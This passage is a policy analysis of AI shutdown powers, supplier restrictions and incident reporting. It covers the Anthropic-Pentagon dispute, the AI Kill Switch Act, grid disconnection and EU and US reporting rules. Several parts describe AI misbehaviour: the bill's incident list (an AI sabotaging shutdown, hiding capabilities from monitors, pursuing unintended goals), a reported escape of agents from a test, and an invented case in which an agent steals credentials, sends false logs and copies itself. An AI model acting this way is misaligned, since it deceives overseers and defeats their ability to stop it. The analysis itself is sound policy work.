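The other dispute concerned the limits a supplier may place on its customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

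Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most, a period that ended on 2 September.

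The Pentagon held that the law limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting two uses, even where the law might allow them. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised.

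That fear is reasonable for any operator whose supplier can change a model remotely. But an "any lawful use" clause would not remove the supplier's technical ability to do so. The department would need a copy that it controls and that the supplier cannot alter. One advantage of Anthropic's open restrictions was that the Pentagon could read them before building anything on Claude. Other operators should compare a supplier's terms of use with all their planned uses of the model, including emergency uses.

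The courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review, so a contractor should check for a later ruling before choosing a model.

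The appeals court ruled 205 days after Anthropic received notice of the designation. Even if the company had won, the ruling would have come too late for an office that had to replace Claude by 2 September.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In the text that Lieu published, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require a developer to stop a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut down the whole system. Disobeying the order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

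The bill would cover a company that operates the AI or a product containing it, offers that AI to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the AI must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing. The bill would not cover a bank that uses a model only internally, but it might cover a cloud company that resells one. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) explains that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

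The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the AI down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- an AI hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

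The last kind has no minimum level of harm. A pumping system that ignored a single instruction might qualify, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

When it wrote the rules on developers' shutdown abilities, CISA would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup. The clause on emergency orders requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but does not expressly require the secretary to consider milder measures or to weigh the harm to a water company or hospital that uses the model. Anyone who wants an express duty to weigh that harm could ask Congress to add it to the clause.

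Operators would also get little warning, because a developer would only have to tell users about an order as soon as practicable after receiving it. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to keep obeying the order, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to court, but the bill gives operators no appeal of their own.

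*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the June withdrawal and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Neither event clearly falls under the bill's text. In June, researchers bypassed a safeguard, which is not in itself one of the bill's four kinds of incident. The July agents escaped from a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but Congress could settle this by adding a sentence. The bill also does not change export controls, so the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June.

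### California and the other federal bills

On 18 November, California published recommendations that include state safety standards, independent testing and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor-elect has said that he will work with the legislature on them from January, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. On 19 November, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would create a federal Office of AI Security.

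In early December, the news site Transformer counted three major federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models: the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would have the strictest pre-release rule, requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. None of the three is law, and neither is the AI Kill Switch Act.

*Bureau of AI* criticises both California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "danger" for not specifying the evidence an official would need. An operator cannot remove that uncertainty, but it can find out in advance which of its services would stop if an official ordered a particular model switched off.

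### For and against a shutdown power

The sponsors' best argument is that the government has already used such a power without proper rules. In June, officials had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and had to improvise with what Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, calls "a blunt trade instrument". He compares his bill to the laws that let agencies recall unsafe food, toys and cars. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also wants a trusted process with proportionate remedies. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

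Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to keep a shutdown capability, but the poll doesn't help an official decide when to shut a system down.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left three things dangerously unclear: who could order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers the first question fairly well, because it names one official. But the Commerce Department would keep its own powers and California may add another, so different authorities could issue conflicting orders about the same model. The bill also does not require an order to distinguish between a model's uses, although one hosted model may help write a student's essay and run a city's pumps. As for when a shutdown would be justified, the bill's list of incidents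 is more specific than the other proposals, apart from its broad last category.

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares a mandatory kill switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994. The piece argues that banks, power grids and water systems will depend on AI agents, so a compulsory switch would create a point of failure for all of them. It adds that foreign governments might avoid American models that Washington could turn off.

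The security objection is weaker than it seems, because suppliers of hosted models can already switch them off, and the June withdrawal needed no new mechanism. A law could still add a risk if attackers learned to forge an official order, so a supplier should confirm any order through a second channel before carrying it out. The concern about foreign customers is stronger, but the June order had already given those customers reason to worry. On balance, a statute with defined triggers and graduated steps would be better for operators than another improvised letter, especially if it also required officials to consider the services that depend on the model.

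### Cutting the electricity

If a supplier cannot or will not stop a dangerous system, the government might try to cut its power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 28 October 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully.

One proposed sequence for stopping an AI agent has six responses. The developer or the operator first has to detect the problem, then revoke the agent's credentials or disconnect it from networks. The developer can then shut down the model, or the data centre's operator can shut down the building's computers. The next step is to force internet companies to cut the connection, which requires reaching many private firms without missing one. The last step, disconnecting the building from the electricity grid, is the least precise and costs the most.

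Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, creates new credentials for itself and sends the company false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted copy. Even if officials learned what was happening, they would still have to find the computers. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so there are more places where it could be running, and they are smaller and harder to spot.

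If a data centre lost its grid connection, its backup power could keep the agent running, as backup power did for data centres in two recent events. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or more, and an agent that can copy itself elsewhere needs much less time. Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and that cutting grid power would be a weak last resort. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

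The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic was easy to find and obeyed. Official shutdown powers therefore work faster against cooperative suppliers, which utilities and banks are likely to use, than against a hidden system. A grid company should decide in advance who would check the legality of an order to disconnect a data centre. It should consider how disconnection would disturb the grid and affect other customers in the building, who may be running services that people need.

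### What an operator can arrange, and what it costs

An operator has several ways to prepare for losing a model, and each covers a different kind of loss.

| Measure | When it helps | When it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal | The supplier retires a model for business reasons | A government demands an immediate stop | A higher price or a longer commitment |
| Fixed version | The supplier releases an update | The supplier retires the version or changes its safeguards | Missed improvements; a large round of tests when the version ends |
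| Older model from the same supplier | An order names only the newest model | A ban covers the whole supplier | Testing a second model; often weaker results |
| Second supplier | One supplier fails or faces a ban | One order covers both, or both use the same failed cloud | A second contract and security review; two sets of tests |
| Locally run model | A supplier or cloud company cuts access | The local equipment fails, or the law forbids using the model | Servers, specialist staff and responsibility for security |

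A contract clause on notice of model changes can also cover withdrawals. It can require the supplier to give six months' notice before retiring a model and to report any government order at once, unless the law forbids disclosure. It can also ban the supplier from sending the operator's requests to a different model without consent. A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of this, and then has to recognise that it is accepting the risks in the supplier's standard terms.

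With a fixed version, the operator keeps running the model its staff tested, which matters for an agent with permission to act, but the model's known faults also remain. The operator therefore needs to set a date for testing each replacement, well before the supplier retires the old version. It should also ask whether the safeguards around the model will stay unchanged, because the change to Fable 5 came from a separate classifier.

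An older model from the same supplier is the cheapest backup. It would have been enough in June, because Anthropic's other models stayed available, but it would not have helped a Pentagon office that had to remove all of Anthropic's products.

*Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, recommends fallback models that staff have tested in advance. It also advises keeping a list of every process that names a specific model, and adding a layer of software that lets staff redirect work to another supplier. That layer needs maintenance and can fail. Instructions written for one model may also work badly with another, so a contract with a second supplier is of little use until staff have tried its model on real tasks. Forrester suggests that customers outside the United States consider suppliers in other regions, since one export order could cover several American companies.

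The value of a second supplier depends on how much it would cost the operator to work without the AI. Suppose a bank expects to lose access to its AI system for 18 days once every five years, and working without it would cost €40,000 a day. The bank's expected loss is €144,000 a year. If keeping a second supplier ready costs €100,000 a year, it pays for itself if it prevents at least 70% of that loss. A water utility that expects the same interruptions, but whose older automation can take over at an extra cost of €500 a day, would expect to lose only €1,800 a year, so it should spend the money on maintaining that automation instead.

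A locally run model gives the operator the most control, because nobody outside can switch it off unless it has to contact a licence server. This suits the intelligence service in the analyst example, which could keep a fixed copy on its own network but would then have to find and fix the model's security faults itself. Servers kept idle for an emergency cost nearly as much as servers in daily use, so it makes sense to give the local model some routine work, which also shows whether it still performs well. A government can still restrict the use of a local model by law, and in the summer of 2026 American officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

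Companies can also prepare for orders based on nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. An American utility that could show who used its system might regain access sooner. But collecting that information creates privacy and discrimination risks, and it would not have kept the service running on 12 June, when Anthropic cut off all users.

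### Exit plans for EU banks

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has required EU banks to do some of this preparation since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28, a bank needs an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, which would include a hosted model that runs payments. The bank must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house.

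Article 30 requires the contract for such a service to include notice periods, a duty on the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps providing it. These terms make a planned departure much safer. They also cost money, because the bank may pay two suppliers while staff test the new model and move the records.

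A supplier that has received a government order may be unable to honour the transition period in its contract. Nearly all employees of a European bank are foreign nationals under American export law, so an order like the one in June would cut them off regardless of the contract. The bank therefore needs one version of its exit plan that can assume months of cooperation from the supplier, and another that works without notice or the supplier's help, using only data the bank already holds.

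Staff can test the second version by blocking the supplier's address at the bank's own firewall, first in a quiet hour and later at the end of the month, when many salaries are due. The test takes some staff time and delays a few payments. Staff may also find that the second supplier rents the same model from the first.

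## Keeping records and reporting failures

Operators may have to send their first reports to regulators within an hour or two of an AI failure, often before the service is working again. Staff can write these reports only from records the system was already keeping when it failed.

### What an operator should be able to show

After stopping an AI system, an operator should be able to show:

- which version of the model ran, and its instructions, permissions, safeguards and limits at that moment;
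- what it received, including sensor readings, documents and replies from other software;
- what it produced, and which of its outputs took effect;
- who was on duty and which alarms reached them;
- who stopped it, how and when, and when its last command reached the equipment;
- when staff last tested the stop and the fallback successfully, and how long each took.

The operator has to save the model's outputs as well as its inputs, because a language model can answer the same question differently the next time, and the supplier may have retired that version. Lack of storage is rarely a good reason not to save them. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, with 20 kilobytes of text for each, produces about 37 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, since the logs may contain details of customers' payments or secret reports, so the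 operator should restrict who can read them.

The system should copy each log entry to a separate computer immediately. Rogers' staff at first could not read the logs on their failed routers. All the computers also need synchronised clocks. Investigators of the 2003 blackout spent much effort putting events in order because many recorded times did not match.

Staff should copy the faulty system before they repair it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked copy, requires a supplier investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for an investigation. The proposed American rule on cyber incidents would require companies to keep the relevant records for two years after their last report.

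### Why the AI needs its own identity

If an AI agent changes a pump's speed through an engineer's account, the log will show that the engineer made the change. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether it was her, the agent or an intruder with her password. She may be blamed for a change she knew nothing about. The company may also not know which reports it must file, because some reporting duties apply only to attacks.

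Each agent needs its own account, and each sub-agent needs an identity that can be traced to the agent that created it. When a person approves an action, the log should name both that person and the agent that proposed it. Firms in Europe's securities markets already do some of this, because they must identify the algorithm behind a trade when they report it to regulators.

An attacker can take over an agent and use its permissions, so a separate identity does not prove that the agent acted on its own. Investigators need the agent's inputs to find the attacker's instruction.

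### Who must report what

The main reporting duties cover AI errors even if nobody attacked the system, except for the two American rules written specifically for cyber incidents.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does an AI error without an attacker count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC cyber incident standard, CIP-008 | A malicious or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts important grid computers, or attempts to | One hour after the company determines that it is reportable; the end of the next day for attempts | The grid industry's information-sharing centre; in the US, also CISA | Only while it looks suspicious |
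| NERC event standard, EOP-004 | Events such as losing 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes (200 for smaller companies) | 24 hours after recognition or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | NERC and others named in the company's plan | Yes |
| US Department of Energy emergency form, DOE-417 | Events such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes | One hour | Department of Energy | Yes |
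| CIRCIA, not yet in force | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Not once the company knows the cause |
| FCC outage rules, for mobile companies | Usually an outage of at least 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | Two hours for a notice, three days for a first report, 30 days for a final one | FCC | Yes |
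| US bank notification rule | A material disruption to banking, actual or reasonably likely | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has occurred | The bank's main federal regulator | Yes |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, then one month for a final report | National response team or authority | Yes |
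| DORA | A "major" incident affecting critical services | Four hours after classification and at most 24 hours after awareness; an update within 72 hours, then a final report within a month | Financial supervisor | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Yes, but the supplier reports |

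The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does not oblige any company to report incidents until a final rule takes effect. That rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Other rules, such as the grid's cyber incident standard, already require some companies to report to CISA. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the text of the final rule is not public, so its scope may differ from the 2024 proposal.

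In that proposal, CISA wrote that an incident counts "regardless of cause", which seems to include AI errors. But a company that knows the cause for certain would have to report only if somebody acted "without lawful authority". If it doesn't know the cause but reasonably believes an intruder may have been involved, it would also have to report. A utility could therefore have to report an event that it later finds was its own AI's mistake. It is less clear whether an agent that uses a password nobody gave it is acting without authority, and the final rule would be a good place to settle that.

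The start date of the AI Act's reporting duty (Article 73) is also unclear. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended Article 113, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date and lists the parts of the Act that start later. The list omits Article 73 but includes the rules that define a high-risk system, which start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, it is doubtful that any Annex III system is legally high-risk, so there is probably nothing to report. A supplier that wants to be safe can report anyway.

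Even once it takes effect, the two-day deadline will rarely apply. It covers disruption that is both serious and irreversible, and a power cut that ends after four hours is hard to call irreversible. The power cut would still have to be reported if it killed or seriously injured someone, or caused serious harm to property or the environment. The operator should tell the supplier immediately, because the 15-day reporting period can start when the operator becomes aware of the incident. Suppliers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

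### What is known about defence and intelligence

No public American rule gives intelligence agencies a deadline specifically for reporting AI errors. ICD 505 requires a process for responding to inaccurate outputs, but agencies do not publish those processes or say how often they use them.

Some general reporting duties could apply to AI failures. Federal law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of significant intelligence failures. A wrong AI summary that led to a strike might qualify, but the law does not mention AI or set a reporting deadline in hours. The Pentagon's oversight rules also require staff to report intelligence activities that may breach the law or an Intelligence Community Directive (ICD). On a plain reading, this would include ignoring ICD 505's labelling rule, but not a wrong summary that followed every rule.

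More is public about defence contractors, who already have to report cyber incidents affecting certain military information within 72 hours. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that upcoming rules will apply the same deadline to breaches at federal contractors generally. These rules mainly protect information, so they would seldom cover a model that misjudged a report without exposing it. In Europe, NIS2 largely excludes defence and national security bodies, much as the AI Act does.

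### An error at nine o'clock on a Tuesday

Suppose an AI system makes an error at 09:00 on a Tuesday. Staff notice at 09:20, and the company immediately recognises that the incident is serious. Staff stop the AI at 09:30 and restore the service at 13:00. Nobody attacked the system. The table uses invented effects, each of which meets the threshold for reporting.

| Operator and effect | Who must hear | Latest time |
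|---|---|---|
| US grid company; 350 megawatts of demand cut off | Department of Energy | Tuesday 10:00 |
| | NERC | Wednesday 16:00 |
| US water utility; pressure so low that the water may be unsafe | Customers and the state regulator | Wednesday 09:20 |
| EU water utility or mobile company; a district without service | National response team or authority | Wednesday 09:20; Friday 09:20; final report a month after the second |
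| EU bank; €2 million lost and payments halted | Financial supervisor | Tuesday 15:30; Friday 15:30; final report a month after the second |
| US bank; most customers unable to pay | Main federal regulator | Wednesday 21:20 |
| US mobile company; 40,000 customers cut off, including from 911 | Emergency call centres | Tuesday 10:00 |
| | FCC | Tuesday 11:30; Friday 09:30; final report within 30 days |
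| US intelligence service; a misleading summary | Everyone who received it | No public deadline; at once in practice |

The grid company has 40 minutes to make its first report after noticing the fault, because the safest reading of the energy department's one-hour limit counts from the start of the outage. The mobile company's outage affects 40,000 customers, so it reaches 900,000 user-minutes after 22.5 minutes, but it becomes reportable only after 30 minutes, at 09:30. The two-hour limit starts then.

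The European bank's reporting deadline depends partly on its fallback. Under DORA's detailed rules, an incident that involves no intruder is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of a set of thresholds. One is a loss above €100,000, and another is more than two hours without a critical service. Stopping the agent at 09:30 also stopped the payments, so the bank crossed the two-hour threshold at 11:30 and had four hours to report. If staff had been sending payments by hand by 10:00 and the bank had crossed no other threshold, it might not have had to report the €2 million AI error to its supervisor.

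Three of these reports are due while engineers are still restoring the service, so the operator should assign the reporting to someone who isn't involved in the repair and give them a contact list and partly completed forms. A first report can be short. It should separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect, because an early guess about a cyberattack is hard to retract once several agencies have it.

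### Reporting under two regimes

Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility can owe several federal agencies reports on the same cyber incident, each with its own deadline and definition. In the paper's example, reporting is fairly simple for a grid company because NERC accepts the energy department's form, though the company must still send the form to both.

Sending a report to one agency does not usually satisfy a duty to report to another. Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours, but this does not by itself excuse the company from reporting to CISA. CIRCIA would excuse a company that has already sent a substantially similar report to another agency only if CISA has an agreement with that agency. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*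 (2026), the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, but companies cannot judge the result until they see the text.

EU banks report under DORA instead of NIS2. If the AI exposed personal data, the bank must normally also tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. A bank with customers in both Europe and the United States would report to its European supervisor by 15:30 on Tuesday and to its American regulator by 21:20 on Wednesday. It should write one account of the facts, with times, and use it to complete every form, so that both regulators receive the same version. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several EU laws. That would save some duplicate work, but banks would still have to track different deadlines.

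### When someone stops the AI in time

If the water utility's staff had noticed the error at 09:02 and disconnected the AI before the pressure fell, they would probably not have had to report it to anyone. The fault might be in a product that fifty other utilities use, and those utilities would not hear about it unless the first utility or its supplier chose to tell them.

In the United States, Congress left near misses out of CIRCIA. The definition of a cyber incident in the U.S. Code excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" endangers a system. CISA acknowledged in its proposal that "good policy rationales exist for both approaches", but concluded that the law limited it to incidents with actual effects. Covering near misses would require a change in the law. The grid's cyber standard does cover failed attacks, so a grid company must report a hacker's failed attempt to disrupt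 an important computer. But the company does not have to report an incident in which a person stops its own AI seconds before it cuts power to a city.

NIS2 defines near misses and lets companies report them voluntarily. Reporting some AI near misses in the EU will become mandatory in December 2027, when the AI Act starts requiring operators to report high-risk systems that present a risk. American companies can also report voluntarily to CISA, which can protect what they submit from disclosure. But on CISA's new form, as Mascellino describes it, companies indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and none of these categories covers an AI that simply made a bad decision.

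The main argument for compulsory reports is that near misses are more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults. If 100 utilities run the same pumping agent and each stops it just in time to prevent an accident once every two years, no single utility will see a pattern, but a central body would receive about one report a week. Voluntary reporting may miss many of these cases, because a company gains little by admitting that its AI nearly caused a flood.

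Compulsory reporting of near misses is also workable in at least one industry. American nuclear plants have long had to report most unplanned shutdowns of a running reactor within hours, including those that staff start by hand, so the regulator learns about shutdowns that worked.

The main argument against a duty to report every stop is that it would discourage stops. An employee who expects an inspector's questions may wait another minute to be sure. In the earlier example of an AI that takes ten harmful actions a day, a company that caught them all would also have to file 3,650 reports a year, and a regulator could not read that many from every company. A collection of such reports would also be useful to attackers. Companies already think the planned rules go too far, since many comments on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope and less burden.

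Aviation encourages reporting by protecting people who report. Pilots and others in the United States can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 voluntary reports a year. This is good evidence that protection leads to more reports, but it is weaker evidence about AI suppliers and utilities, because pilots worry about losing their licences while companies worry about lawsuits and losing customers.

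A narrow duty to report AI failures that were stopped in time seems justified. It would apply only where the AI controlled equipment, payments or a network, and where the failure would probably have met an existing reporting threshold if it had not been stopped. Companies would not have to report rejected drafts or harmless false alarms. They could have 30 days to report, since there is no emergency left to manage, and the report would go to a body that cannot fine them for the event. That body should publish the faults without naming the companies and quickly tell the supplier's other customers. Before any law requires it, operators can record each stop with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and require suppliers by contract to pass on warnings from other customers.
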